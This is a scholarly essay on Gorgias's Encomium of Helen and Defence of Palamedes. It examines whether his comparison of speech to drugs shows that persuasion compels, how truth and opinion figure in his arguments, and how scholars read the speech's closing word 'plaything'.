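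Horky (2006), in *The Imprint of the Soul*, observes that nearly every ancient school located the source of feelings outside the person. But Gorgias took his comparison from medicine, and according to *Causality, Agency, and the Limits of Medicine*, the Hippocratic writers dealt with causes more than with motivations and were reluctant to aim their treatments at anything that expressed the patient's own agency. That was reasonable for a physical complaint such as an excess of phlegm. Helen's wish to go to Troy, however, is a motivation, and comparing speech with a drug lets Gorgias treat that wish as one more cause.

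Other facts about drugs fit Gorgias's argument less well. Drugs can fail, and their effects depend on the dose and the patient. If speech is like that, Paris's words might have worked on Helen only because of something about her. Gorgias would then have to show that no woman in her position could have resisted them, which he does not try to do.

Plutarch tells a story in which someone asked the poet Simonides why the Thessalians were the only people he did not deceive, and he replied that they were too insensitive to be deceived by him. Alencar and Barros (2021), in *A soberania do discurso em Górgias*, use this story as evidence that Gorgias saw a limit to the power of speech. The evidence is weak, because the reply was reassigned to Gorgias by a modern scholar, Mario Untersteiner. Whoever said it, the joke depends on the familiar fact that the same words affect some people and not others.

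People are also sometimes to blame for having taken a drug. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even though alcohol had impaired his judgement, because he chose to drink. If Helen knew what Paris wanted and went on listening to him night after night, her case might be similar. If he caught her off guard with a lie, her case is closer to that of someone whose wine was drugged. Gorgias's comparison covers both cases, so it cannot by itself show that she is innocent.

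The comparison isn't perfect in another respect either. The drugs in §14 remove something from the body, while the speeches mostly add something to the soul. Speech does remove fear and pain in §8, but in §9, where Gorgias discusses poetry, the hearers acquire fear and pity and nothing purges them of these emotions. The removal of fear in §8 might still be connected with Aristotle's later claim that tragedy achieves a *katharsis*, or purging, of pity and fear, and Alencar and Barros cite a suggestion along these lines, but Aristotle never explains in the *Poetics* what he means by *katharsis*.

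### Good and evil persuasion

Gorgias's phrase in §14 is literally "a certain evil persuasion", which suggests that he knew of other kinds. The rest of the passage also suggests this, because he says that some drugs cure people and some speeches give them courage or delight. He was also trying to persuade his own audience, so he had good reason to allow that persuasion can do good.

Gorgias never explains how to recognise evil persuasion. He could have meant that it is false, that it harms the hearer, or that the speaker intends harm, and persuasion can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A doctor who tells a frightened patient a comforting lie, for example, says something false that may do good. In Plato's dialogues, Protagoras compares a wise man's words to a doctor's drugs, and Socrates compares rhetoric to cookery. In both comparisons somebody is supposed to know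 what is good for the patient, but Gorgias mentions no doctor when he compares speech to drugs in §14.

Even if there is a good kind of persuasion, it seems to act on the soul in the same way as the evil kind. An unconscious man saved by a medicine has no more part in what happens to him than if he had been poisoned. Suppose a general's speech gives his soldiers courage, as §14 allows, and they hold their ground. If Helen would deserve no blame for acting under persuasion, it is hard to see why the soldiers deserve any credit. Yet Gorgias begins the *Encomium* by insisting that we should honour praiseworthy people and deeds (§1).

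The idea that a *pharmakon* can cure or kill is older than Gorgias. When Helen drugs the wine in the *Odyssey*, Homer remarks that Egypt produces many drugs that heal and many that harm. The comparison of words to medicine is also older if *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally ascribed to Aeschylus, predates the *Helen*, since one of its characters calls words the doctors of a sick temper. Serra (2021), in *At the origins of an analogy*, argues that Gorgias's main innovation was to treat speech as able, like a drug, to cure or to poison. On Serra's reading, citizens cannot immunise themselves in advance, and the best they can do is learn the art of speaking.

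This fits Gorgias's role as a teacher better than his defense of Helen. If training helps people deal with speeches, speech does not overpower everyone equally, and we could ask a persuaded person why she had not been more careful. Perhaps the training only helps people recover afterwards, or answer a bad speech with a better one. In that case Helen still has an excuse for being persuaded, but it does not obviously excuse her staying in Troy for ten years.

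The French philosopher Jacques Derrida made the double sense of *pharmakon* famous in his essay "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968). He concentrates on a story in Plato's *Phaedrus* where the god Theuth offers an Egyptian king the art of writing as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves. Derrida objects to translators who have Theuth offer a "remedy", because this hides the word's other meaning, "poison". He argues that Plato wants to keep living speech and memory separate from writing and mere reminders, but does so with a word whose two senses can't be kept apart. He also cites the *Helen*, where speech is a *pharmakon* even before anyone writes it down.

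Derrida overstates the ambiguity of *pharmakon*. A word can have two meanings without being ambiguous wherever it appears. The English word "drug" covers both aspirin and heroin, but we rarely doubt which kind a pharmacist means. Theuth is plainly offering something beneficial, and the king disagrees with him about its effects, as two doctors might disagree about a treatment. Plato also does not separate speech from writing as neatly as Derrida's argument requires. Near the end of the *Phaedrus*, Socrates is as dismissive of speeches that people recite without questioning or teaching as he is of written ones. Gorgias explicitly distinguishes drugs that end disease from drugs that end life. Derrida is right about the more modest point that calling speech a *pharmakon* does not tell us whether to welcome it or avoid it.

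### From pleasure to belief

Gorgias lists many effects of speech but doesn't explain how it produces them. In Segal's account, pleasure prepares the hearer and emotion then moves him. Segal treats the pleasure (or pain) as a passive response to the beauty of the words, and fear, pity and boldness as active responses. As Futter objects, this account leaves out belief.

Futter tries to supply the missing step with the idea of an illusion. The sound of the prose pleases the listener without making any particular claim attractive, but it changes how everything seems to him, just as his own face in the mirror looks different on a good day. While he is in this mood, emotions make particular things look good, bad or frightening. According to Futter, Gorgias first makes the listener pity Helen, and the pity then makes her look like a victim. This reverses the usual view that we pity someone because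 we judge her to be a victim. The praise of Helen's birth and beauty in §§3–5 helps, because it is difficult to blame someone you have just been admiring.

This is an improvement on Segal, since it explains what happens to an audience that only has to change its mind. But Futter's own example is a problem for the compulsion claim. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, but you no longer believe that they are. The illusion forces an appearance on you, but not a belief. If Paris's words worked like this, Helen could not have stopped Troy from looking attractive, but she could still have wondered whether it was. Gorgias might answer that she had no way to check, since people know so little about most things (§11). But then her defence would again be ignorance, and the power of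 the words would matter much less.

Futter goes further and suggests that Gorgias would have explained logical argument in the same way. When a conclusion follows from its premises, we sense that it fits them, and Futter compares this to our sense that a work of art is as it should be. He concedes that Gorgias never discusses the question explicitly. His best evidence is that §13 puts philosophers' debates next to courtroom speeches as examples of the same power. If he is right, a valid proof acts on the soul by the same mechanism as a spell, and we cannot use the drug comparison to explain how informing people differs from overpowering them.

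Drake reads the speech as describing a more violent process, in which language and perception press on the soul and deform it until the person loses touch with her memories and her habitual way of life. He describes this as a disease that robs her of agency, temporarily or permanently. This account would excuse Helen more completely than any other, because we do not blame people for what they do in a delirium. It fits the soldiers who forget the law at the sight of armour (§16) and the people whom terrible sights drive mad (§17). It fits persuasion less well, because the persuaded soul in §12 believes what it hears and approves of what is done, and someone in a delirium is in no condition to approve of a plan.

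Łapiński attributes the power of speech to the unity of soul and body. Words affect the soul, and the body responds by shuddering and weeping, while sights enter through the eyes and leave marks on the soul. As Barnes explains, *psyche* had once meant something like smoke that leaves the body at death, but in Gorgias's time it was coming to mean the seat of sensation, thought and emotion. Gorgias is one of the earliest surviving authors to use the word in the newer sense, and he does so 14 times in this short speech. Łapiński notes that the classicist John Burnet, who credited Socrates with a new conception of the soul, overlooked the *Helen*.

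If soul and body are so closely joined, the comparison with drugs is more than a figure of speech. But a bodily process does not necessarily compel anyone. If everything in the soul has a bodily side, so does careful thought, and Helen's body would have been just as involved if she had considered Paris's offer for a month and turned it down.

### The wiser spectator

In another work, now lost, Gorgias spoke well of people who let words deceive them. Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, preserves the remark (fragment B23). Gorgias called tragedy a deception (*apate*) in which the deceiver is more just than someone who does not deceive, and the deceived person is wiser than someone who is not. Plutarch explains that the deceiver has done what he promised, and that only an insensitive person fails to be caught by the pleasure of words.

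So Gorgias did not think that being deceived was always a misfortune. A spectator goes to a tragedy to be deceived, and his response is partly his own achievement. In §14, by contrast, the hearer contributes nothing. Alencar and Barros generalize from the fragment, arguing that people undergo deception willingly and are educated by it, while persuasion is violent and poisons them. This does not fit §8, where Gorgias supposes that the same speech persuaded Helen and deceived her soul, and treats both as done to her.

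Alencar and Barros also quote a better suggestion from Aldo Dinucci, who thinks that a fiction becomes harmful when the hearer takes it for the truth. This distinguishes Helen from the spectator in the theatre, provided that Paris lied to her, but it does so by what each of them knew rather than by how strongly the words affected them. The spectator may well have had the larger dose, since he wept and shuddered all afternoon even though he knew that nobody had died.

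## Astronomers, courts and philosophers: opinion, truth and false speech

In §11 Gorgias argues that speech would not affect people as it does now if everyone remembered the whole past, understood the present and foresaw the future. But most people, he says, rely on opinion about most subjects, and opinion is slippery and unstable.

The text is uncertain in places, and an editor supplied the word for grasping the present. Translators also disagree about what would change if people knew more. Kennedy writes that speech "would not be similarly similar", which is awkward English, while others take Gorgias to mean that it would not deceive people in the same way. On either reading, speech owes some of its power to the hearer's ignorance. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to drugs three sections later, because a purge works even on a doctor who knows what is in it.

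Gorgias also claims less here than his defence of Helen needs. He is talking about most people and most subjects, and he says that examining the present is not easy, without saying that it is impossible.

### Does all persuasion use false speech?

Scholars have long disagreed about the sentence that opens §11. It begins *hosoi de hosous peri hoson*, and *hosoi* can mean either "as many as" or "how many!". Kennedy chooses the first meaning, so in his translation everyone who persuades does so by making up a false argument. Segal read the sentence this way too, and so do most interpreters, according to Wilburn's *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos* (2023). But Bermúdez's *Truth and falsehood for non-representationalists* (2017) takes Gorgias to be exclaiming at how many people have persuaded how many others, about how many things, with false speech. Wolfgang-Rainer Mann reads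 it the same way. Wilburn printed the exclamation in his 2023 article but the general statement in *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024), a chapter in a collection edited by J. Clerk Shaw.

Bermúdez argues that nothing in the Greek requires the word "all". This is not decisive, since "as many as persuade" can easily amount to "all who persuade". However, reading the sentence as a statement requires supplying a main verb, as Kennedy does with "do so", while the exclamation is complete without one. The exclamation also fits better with what comes next, where Gorgias explains that people know very little. This explains well why false speech succeeds so often, but not why true speech would never persuade anybody.

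Vessela Valiavitcharska, who replied to Segal in 2006, rejects the general statement on broader grounds, arguing that for Gorgias correct speech is true and does not deceive. If he thought that all persuasion was false, he would be promising in §2 to show his audience the truth and admitting in §11 that he could convince them only by lying. Gorgias might have enjoyed that contradiction, but we should not translate the passage that way when the Greek allows a simpler reading.

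Translating the line as an exclamation is probably right. But if false speech has persuaded so many people about so many things, being convinced is poor evidence of having heard the truth, and Gorgias offers hearers no way to tell true speech from false. The translation also doesn't settle how powerful he thought speech was. Mann accepts the exclamation and still thinks that Gorgias affirms the power of speech in the *Helen* without reservation.

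### What a hearer could check

Gorgias claims in §13 that persuasion, combined with speech, can shape the soul in any way. As evidence he cites astronomers, courtroom speakers and philosophers, whose audiences were in very different positions.

Gorgias says that astronomers replace one opinion with another, and so make incredible and unclear things visible to "the eyes of opinion". Anaxagoras, who taught in Athens, said that the sun was a burning stone bigger than the Peloponnese. An Athenian who had always thought that the sun was a god could not go there to check. According to the philosopher Alexander Mourelatos, whom Wilburn quotes, astronomers cannot base their words directly on anyone's experience, because nobody can observe the things they describe.

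But some astronomical claims can be checked. Anaxagoras also said that the moon goes dark when the earth blocks the sun's light. If so, lunar eclipses can happen only at full moon, which a hearer could check by watching the sky for some years. Anaxagoras was right, and Gorgias never says that the astronomers' speeches are false. This makes them an awkward example for anyone who wants to separate informing people from overpowering them. Hearers who believed Anaxagoras about eclipses replaced a worse opinion with a better one, but if they believed him only because he spoke well, they would have accepted a bad theory just as readily.

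Gorgias next describes contests in which one speech, "written with art but not spoken with truth", sways a large crowd. He calls these contests *anankaious*, a word related to *ananke* ("necessity"). Kennedy translates it as "logically necessary" and Wilburn as "compelling", while Futter takes the phrase to mean legal debates. A court is the natural setting for such a speech, since Athenian juries could number several hundred.

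Jurors usually had to judge a past event that none of them had seen. Wilburn quotes a passage about this difficulty from Isocrates's *Antidosis*, a defence speech for an imaginary trial. Isocrates says that if he were on trial for a criminal act, he could not show the jurors the act, and they would have to guess what happened from what the speakers said. But his accuser objects to his words, so he can present the words themselves, and the jurors will vote from clear knowledge instead of opinion.

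In some trials a jury can inspect the main evidence for itself. In others it can at least compare two stories, listen to the witnesses and consider who has a reason to lie. Gorgias leaves this out and describes the effect of a single speech, although an Athenian court also heard the opponent. A juror who has listened to both sides may still not know what happened, but he is better placed to judge than Helen would be if she had heard only Paris.

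With the philosophers, Gorgias emphasises speed. He says their quick thinking shows how easily people's trust in an opinion changes. Barnes mentions an example from Plato's *Euthydemus* among the unlikely arguments that intellectuals of the period liked to construct. Ctesippus has a dog, and the dog has puppies, so the dog is a father. The dog is also his, so it is his father. The hearer can find the mistake by noticing that something can be his, and be a father, without being his father. This doesn't require having witnessed a crime or measured the sun, but it does take a moment's thought, which a fast talker does not allow.

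These hearers do not all have the same excuse. Someone who hears that the sun is a stone can do little except withhold judgement. A juror can check part of what he hears, and should. A man who loses an argument about his dog is partly to blame if he believes the conclusion, because he could have asked to hear the argument again more slowly. Gorgias presents all of them as evidence of one power, which overlooks the difference between people who cannot check a speech and people who do not bother. Helen probably fell between the two. She could not see the future, but she could have asked other people about Paris, and nothing in the speech suggests that she had to answer him at once.

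### Words and the things they are about

In *On Not Being*, Gorgias gives a more radical reason to doubt that speech informs anyone. He argues that nothing exists, that if anything did exist nobody could know it, and that if anyone could know it he could not communicate it. The treatise is lost. Rodriguez (2019), in *Untying the Gorgianic 'Not'*, explains that we have only two summaries, which differ. One is by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical philosopher who lived several centuries after Gorgias, and the other is anonymous. Many scholars now prefer the anonymous one because its vocabulary fits Gorgias's period better. But its text has so many gaps and mistakes that one scribe asked readers not to blame him, since he was only copying what he saw.

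Gorgias bases his argument about communication on the difference between words and the things they are about. Someone who has never seen a colour cannot come to know it by hearing its name. In the anonymous summary he adds that two people cannot have the same thing in their minds. Even one person perceives differently by sight and by hearing, and differently at different times. Sextus reports another argument, that contact with a flavour gives rise to the word for it, so things explain our words rather than being revealed by them.

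Taken literally, this refutes itself because, as Barnes observes, Gorgias is using speech to communicate that speech cannot communicate ideas. Barnes takes the treatise to be partly a joke at the expense of the Eleatics, philosophers who held that what is not is unreal, unthinkable and unspeakable. Gorgias makes the same claims about what is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the treatise as probably a caricature. Morris Lazerowitz, whose reading appears in *The Argument from Illusion in Gorgias' Treatise On What Is Not*, found a more modest claim in the third part, that a speaker cannot know whether other people understand his words as he does. This version does not refute itself, because Gorgias could be communicating successfully without being able to tell.

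Even if the treatise is a joke, it is hard to reconcile with the *Helen*. If words cannot convey things to a hearer, it is unclear how they could make him shudder, let alone make Helen sail to Troy.

In 1987 Mourelatos proposed a solution, which Bermúdez adopts, that explains how, for Gorgias, speech can have enormous effects although it conveys nothing. On Mourelatos's reading, Gorgias thinks that words work as substitutes for things and represent neither things nor ideas in the mind. We have learned to connect a word with an experience, so the word can produce the same reaction as the experience. If a man shouts that a bull is loose in the marketplace, people run as they would from the bull, whether or not they share his idea of a bull.

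Barnes objects that the passage of Sextus that Mourelatos relies on does not support this. Gorgias says there that things give rise to words, but not that words then act on hearers as things do. Barnes's own solution, that opinion is the organ with which we take in speech, also explains why speech deceives us more easily than sight does. We cannot choose what things look like (§15), but a speaker can present almost anything to the eyes of opinion.

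Barnes is right about Sextus, but Mourelatos has better evidence in the *Helen* itself, where poetry makes people weep over misfortunes they have not witnessed (§9). Which of them is right makes little difference to the question of blame. On both accounts, the man who shouts about the bull empties the marketplace whether or not there is one, because a liar affects his hearers in the same way as an honest speaker.

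### Truth as a standard for speakers

Jürgen Habermas complained that Richard Rorty's view of language left Rorty unable to distinguish learning from indoctrination. Bermúdez thinks Gorgias can answer this kind of complaint, even if he regards speech only as a means of producing effects. On Bermúdez's interpretation, a speech is false if people who act on it are likely to make practical mistakes. It counts as true if it withstands an opponent's criticism better than its rivals do, and hearers can also test it against their own experience.

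Neither definition is quite satisfactory. Bermúdez counts a speech as false when it takes the place of direct experience, because relying on it is risky. But a traveller's accurate directions also take the place of experience. If those directions count as false, then almost all persuasion uses false speech, and Bermúdez has brought back the claim he removed from §11. The test of criticism has the opposite fault, since consistent lies pass it. Bribed witnesses who have rehearsed their story may contradict themselves less than honest ones do.

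Gorgias's own wording is simpler evidence that he distinguished true speech from persuasive speech. He describes a successful court speech as "not spoken with truth", which he could not do if a speech were true whenever it persuaded a crowd. He also begins the *Helen* by saying that truth is the *kosmos* (both "order" and "ornament") of a speech, as beauty is of a body and wisdom of a soul (§1). In §2 he promises to add reasoning to his speech, prove the truth and put an end to ignorance.

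Leeten, in *Alētheia in Gorgias of Leontini*, argues that Gorgias treats truth as a definable criterion of speech with a role in moral education, not just as decoration. Serra (2022), in *The Efficacy of True Speech*, also opposes the widespread view that Gorgias leaves no room for truth. But Łapiński describes Gorgias's rhetoric as an art that aims at persuasion and is indifferent to truth. Fountoulakis and Simos (2026), in *Gorgias' Rhetorical Thought*, hold that persuasion works by changing belief rather than by giving access to objective truth.

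Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate how a speech works from what makes it good. A forged coin buys bread just as a genuine one does, but it is still a forgery. Likewise, Gorgias can think that true and false speeches persuade by the same means, but that only true ones are as a speech ought to be. Fountoulakis and Simos could therefore be right about how persuasion works, and this would not count against §1.

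Still, this is a standard for speakers, and it does little to help hearers decide whether to believe them, since a liar would also begin by promising to tell the truth. Gorgias's promise of reasoning might seem more useful, because hearers can examine an argument for themselves. Valiavitcharska doubts that Gorgias thought reasoning made a speech true, since the philosophers in §13 surely reason as well. Bermúdez replies that some reasoning can lead to the truth even if other reasoning misleads, and that Gorgias connects reasoning with truth in §2. This reply is fair, but it requires hearers to tell good reasoning from bad, and the quick exchanges in §13 give them little chance to do so.

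### People who already know

Wilburn argues that, according to §11, speech can change a person's beliefs but has no power over what the person knows. He thinks Gorgias relies on the everyday Greek assumption that we know what we have perceived for ourselves. Someone who saw a murder at close range knows that it happened, and an eloquent defence lawyer will not persuade him otherwise. Gorgias draws a similar contrast between knowledge and opinion in the *Defence of Palamedes*.

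In his chapter for Shaw's collection, Wilburn applies this to Helen. In the *Iliad* she wishes that she had died on the day she followed Paris to Troy. Wilburn says that no words could have moved her if she had known what misery was coming. Alcibiades talked the Athenians into invading Sicily in 415 BC, and Wilburn says that he too would have failed if they had known that the expedition would end in a terrible defeat.

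If Wilburn is right, speech overpowers only people who lack knowledge, so the compulsion claim needs to be qualified. But he warns that this makes little practical difference, since Gorgias thinks very few people have knowledge. Helen's defence benefits because she, like everyone else in Sparta, did not know the future. The same defence would also help anyone who took bad advice about what to do next, including people who could easily have guessed the outcome.

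Knowledge may also be a weaker protection than Wilburn's examples suggest. The soldiers in §16 have long obeyed the law, yet they often run away when they see the enemy's armour. Theatre audiences cry at deaths they know are not real. Wilburn himself accepts that speech can make us imagine things vividly, that this can arouse the same desires and emotions as seeing them, and that we may act on those feelings. So Paris might have persuaded Helen to board the ship without changing anything she knew. She could have foreseen that she would regret it and still gone with him.

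A second limit, according to Wilburn, is that speech cannot give anyone knowledge. If knowledge comes only from experience, even an honest and well-informed speaker can give his hearers no more than a true belief. Plato later distinguished teaching people from merely making them believe something, but on this reading Gorgias could not have done so, because all speech would produce opinion. He could still distinguish sharply between knowledge and opinion, but he could not use that distinction to separate speech that informs from speech that overpowers.

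A remark in §5 counts against this second limit. Gorgias declines to say who took Helen away, or how, because there is no pleasure in telling people what they already know. His listeners had not been in Sparta and knew the story from poets and other people, yet Gorgias calls this knowledge. Wilburn could reply that Gorgias is using the word loosely, which is how Wilburn explains a similar phrase in the *Palamedes*.

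But we normally use the loose sense, and it is enough to distinguish some speeches from others. In one version of the legend, Paris already had a wife near Troy, the nymph Oenone. Suppose one of his sailors had told Helen about her. In the ordinary sense, Helen would then have known something important about Paris, although she had only heard it, and she could have asked him about it before deciding whether to go.

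## Whether Gorgias meant it: the word "plaything" and the Defence of Palamedes

Gorgias ends the *Helen* by saying that he wanted to write an encomium for Helen and a *paignion* for himself (§21). The word is related to the Greek for "child" and means a toy, a game or an amusement. If the whole speech is a joke, he may never have believed that persuasion compels anyone.

The rest of the ending is more earnest. Just before he uses the word "plaything", Gorgias says that he has cleared a woman's name and tried to end unjust blame and ignorant opinion. He then calls the speech an encomium for Helen and a plaything for himself. He could have enjoyed it and still meant it, just as a barrister can enjoy a difficult case while thinking that his client is innocent.

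*Paignion* may also have been the name of a genre. Engler notes that another sophist, Thrasymachus, wrote a collection of speeches called *Paignia*. Barnes mentions display pieces by two of Gorgias's pupils, Polycrates, who praised mice and pebbles, and Alcidamas, who praised death. An audience could enjoy a speech in praise of mice without admiring mice. Gorgias's speech differs in that people really did blame Helen, and one of his arguments, that a woman is not guilty of her own abduction, is correct.

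Aristotle knew Gorgias as someone who joked for a purpose. He reports Gorgias's advice to answer an opponent's seriousness with jokes and his jokes with seriousness. He also preserves Gorgias's pun that certain craftsmen in the city of Larisa made Larisans as others made pots. The pun raises the serious question of whether officials can manufacture a citizen, and Aristotle thought Gorgias made it partly in perplexity and partly in irony. Barnes finds a similar mixture in the *Helen* and calls its account of speech playful and provisional. This describes the tone well, but scholars still disagree about what Gorgias was trying to do.

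### What the speech was for

Segal suggested that the *Helen* served as a formal statement of the aims and methods of Gorgias's art, "a kind of advertisement". This would explain why a travelling teacher spent a third of a speech about Helen on the power of words. John Poulakos went further and took Helen to stand for rhetoric, since both are attractive, unfaithful and disreputable. *Encomium on Helen as Advertisement* offers an admittedly speculative version in which the speech is an allegory of Athenian political life, which let Gorgias promote his idea of persuasion despite its controversial political implications.

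In §12, though, Gorgias says that the persuader does wrong, as a kidnapper does, which is a strange way for a teacher of persuasion to advertise to the fathers of future pupils. Perhaps the hint of danger was part of the attraction, since ambitious young men might well pay for a power that nobody could resist. But advertisers exaggerate, so if Segal is right, we have a reason to discount what Gorgias says about the power of persuasion.

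Edward Schiappa denies that the *Helen* is a disguised defence of rhetoric. He calls it an anachronism to credit the sophists with a theory of rhetoric, and both he and Thomas Cole argue that Plato coined the Greek word for it. Other scholars reply that the word must be older. Schiappa's warning is useful, because in §§8–14 Gorgias discusses poems, spells and astronomy as well as courtroom speeches, and never treats public speaking as a separate subject. But the warning does not undermine the compulsion claim, which is about speech and which Gorgias could make without having a word for rhetoric.

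Michael Gagarin and Jonathan Pratt both doubt that Gorgias endorsed the theory of speech in the *Helen*. Gagarin thinks the sophists cared at least as much about exploring arguments and dazzling an audience as about persuading it. §5 offers some support for this, since Gorgias says there that telling people what they already know carries conviction but brings no delight. If he was aiming at delight, an argument could succeed without convincing anybody.

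Pratt sees the *Helen* as a game for aspiring orators to read and puzzle over. In the speech's last words, Gorgias seems to deny that it was serious, and the reader has to work out what is left. Pratt does not think this makes such speeches worthless, and suggests treating them as intellectual experiments or protests against convention.

Rachel Barney thinks Gorgias does philosophy by "provocation and challenge". Anyone who finds it absurd to acquit Helen on every count has to say which step of the argument is wrong, which is difficult. Barney also says a reader might conclude either that nobody is ever responsible for anything or, more narrowly, that nobody is responsible for actions that are irrational, self-destructive or wrong, as Helen's was. On the narrow version, people could still earn praise for acting well, which would suit the speech's opening claim that we should honour what deserves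 it. But Gorgias gives no reason why speech should compel only bad actions, and the narrow version still excuses Paris.

Engler connects play with education. Sophists taught their pupils to argue both sides of a question and to make the weaker side win. In Helen's case the stronger side was the traditional view that she was guilty, and Gorgias leads his audience to the opposite view. Engler points out that Plato too recommended teaching children through games, so a plaything could also be a lesson. One difficulty is that Gorgias argues only for Helen's innocence and leaves the case against her to the poets, so a pupil who memorised the speech would learn to defend her but would have to construct the prosecution himself.

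Barney's and Engler's readings fit the text best. They explain why Gorgias orders his arguments so carefully and promises to end his audience's ignorance, and why he can still call the speech a plaything. Neither reading requires that he believed speech compels its hearers.

### Convinced and unconvinced readers

Suppose a reader finishes the *Helen* convinced that persuasive speech forces the soul. According to her new belief, the speech forced her to hold it, so her conviction alone is no sign that it is true. By the reasoning of §12, Gorgias has also wronged her. Another reader who notices the tricks and remains unconvinced is evidence against Gorgias's claim in §13 that persuasion can shape the soul in any way.

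This puzzle does not refute the compulsion claim, because a belief that someone forced on us can still be true. Strictly speaking, §12 also concerns only souls that speech has persuaded, so a reader whom it failed to persuade is not a counterexample. Such a reader is a bigger problem for Helen's defence. If an ordinary reader can see through a speech by one of the most famous speakers in Greece, we need to know why Helen could not see through Paris.

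On Segal's reading, Gorgias was advertising, so neither the convinced reader nor the unconvinced one is much of a problem. The advertisement worked on the first, and it doesn't have to work on everybody. If Gagarin and Pratt are right, Gorgias was not asserting the theory at all, and he may have wanted exactly the reader who enjoys the speech without believing it. But then we can't learn from the *Helen* what Gorgias thought persuasion could do. Barney can treat the puzzle as another of Gorgias's provocations.

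Gorgias makes his claims about *logos* without exempting his own, and the *Helen* is a *logos*, so we can ask whether it overpowers its readers without relying on any later idea of rhetoric. This is a reply to an objection Schiappa could make, that the puzzle treats a display speech as a general theory of persuasion, which has to apply to itself.

Engler, who raises the puzzle himself, observes that a treatise would have to say whether speech and love produce involuntary actions always or only sometimes. Gorgias was speaking to a crowd and could rely on its experience that they sometimes do. If they only sometimes do, the puzzle disappears, because there can be readers of both kinds. But Helen's acquittal no longer follows, since we would have to find out whether she acted involuntarily.

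In *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos*, Wilburn leaves open what Gorgias believed, and says that his interpretation of the ideas about speech in Gorgias's works stands whatever attitude Gorgias had to them. This is sensible, since the *Helen* shows what Gorgias could argue and what he expected an audience to follow. For his views on persuasion and blame, it helps to see what he argued when defending someone else.

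### An innocent man with no witnesses

Palamedes was a Greek hero at Troy, famous for his cleverness. In the version of the legend that Euripides seems to have staged in 415 BC, Odysseus forged a letter in which the Trojan king Priam promised Palamedes gold for betraying the Greek camp. Odysseus then buried the gold under Palamedes's tent. The Greeks found it there and condemned Palamedes to death.

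Gorgias writes the speech that Palamedes gives at his trial. He mentions neither the letter nor the buried gold, so his Palamedes must answer a bare accusation with words alone. Giombini (2020), in *Il processo come pretesto. Sul Palamede di Gorgia*, points out that the speech also lacks the testimony and references to law that real courtroom speeches contained.

In §5, Palamedes says he will argue that he could not have betrayed the Greeks even if he had wanted to, and would not have wanted to even if he could.

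Palamedes begins with the practical obstacles (§§6–12). Treason has to start with a conversation, but he and the Trojans had no common language, and an interpreter would have been a witness. Even if they had talked, they would have needed some guarantee, and nobody trusts a traitor's oath. If the guarantee was money, a small sum would not have been worth the risk, and a large one would have needed several men to carry it past the guards. People would have noticed if he spent the money, and it would have done him no good unspent. Finally, he could not have let the enemy in, because other men controlled the gates, guards stood along the walls, and in an army camp everyone sees everything.

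Each time, Palamedes denies that something happened, then grants it for the sake of argument and attacks the next step. Gorgias uses the same pattern in *On Not Being*. Palamedes shows how many unlikely things would have had to go right for him without leaving a single witness, but he does not prove that treason was impossible, since soldiers do sometimes betray their camps.

Palamedes then goes through the possible motives (§§13–21). He could not have hoped to rule the Greeks, who were too many and too good for him, or the Trojans, who had no reason to hand themselves over. He had enough money and plenty of honour. Treason would have harmed his friends and helped his enemies, and he would have been safe nowhere, because even the Trojans would not trust a man who had betrayed his own side. He says people do everything either to gain something or to avoid harm (§19), and treason would have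 brought him only harm.

This picture of human action is very different from the one in the *Helen*. García Peña, in *Una lectura filosófica de la Defensa de Palamedes*, attributes the difference to the two cases. Helen did leave, so Gorgias has to argue that her will was not responsible. Palamedes denies the deed, so he argues about what he was able to do and what he wanted. A good advocate chooses the account of human action that helps his client, so Gorgias need not have changed his mind between the speeches.

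Even so, Palamedes's list of motives leaves out the possibility that a Trojan talked him into treason. If speech can shape a soul in any way the speaker wants, a sufficiently eloquent envoy could have made him betray the Greeks for no reward, and showing that treason was against his interests would not prove his innocence. His argument works only if people generally act for reasons of their own, even after others have spoken to them.

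Palamedes also treats persuasion and force as different things. He argues that he could not have become ruler of the Trojans by either means, because they would not have *wished* to be persuaded and he would not have been *able* to force them (§14). Here, persuasion needs some willingness in the hearer, which is the ordinary Greek view that Gorgias had tried to overturn in §12 of the *Helen*.

### Opinion as a fault

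In §§22–24 Palamedes asks Odysseus whether his accusation rests on knowledge or opinion (*doxa*). If Odysseus saw the crime, he should give the place and time. If he took part in it, he is just as guilty. If he heard about it from someone who took part, that person should come forward and testify. Since Odysseus does none of this, he has only an opinion. Palamedes says that everyone has opinions about everything, and that it is outrageous to prosecute a man on a capital charge because of one.

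Palamedes has no witnesses either, but he argues that his position differs from Odysseus's (§23). Nobody can witness something that did not happen, whereas Odysseus could have found witnesses to a real crime, and even false witnesses to an imaginary one.

In the *Helen*, by contrast, opinion is part of the excuse, because most people have nothing better to rely on (§11). Odysseus could say the same of himself. Palamedes would answer that Odysseus was trying to have a man killed, and that he could have made inquiries or kept quiet. This standard is reasonable, because the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more someone should do to avoid it. But we can also apply it to Helen, who had a husband and child to consider.

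### Strong speech and weak speech

Palamedes ends by telling his judges that laments, pleading and the prayers of friends are useful before a crowd. But these judges are the foremost of the Greeks, he says, and he will win his acquittal by teaching them the truth, not by deceiving them (§33). Engler contrasts this with the *Helen*, where Gorgias openly asks his audience to pity a woman torn from her home and family (§7).

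Palamedes then admits that words cannot make the truth about deeds pure and clear to listeners. If they could, he says, the verdict would already be easy (§35). He therefore asks the judges to keep him under guard and take more time.

Mann emphasises this passage. He thinks that Gorgias celebrates the power of speech in the *Helen* but focuses on its weakness in the *Palamedes*. Palamedes also says near the beginning that the shock of an unproven accusation has left him at a loss for words (§4), which we would hardly expect from a speaker whose words were as irresistible as a god. Mann infers that Gorgias's own views were more complicated than Plato allowed.

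Wilburn reads both works as holding that speech cannot give anyone knowledge. In his view, Palamedes is trying to give the judges a true belief that he is innocent, and regrets in §35 that he can do no more. In §22 Palamedes seems to allow that Odysseus might know of the crime from an accomplice, but Wilburn points out that Palamedes then says only that the accomplice's testimony would make the charge more trustworthy.

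Wilburn is right about §35. Palamedes says there that speech is bad at making the truth plain, but speech can still be very good at producing beliefs and emotions. The two may be connected, because if words made the truth obvious, Odysseus's lie would have no chance of being believed.

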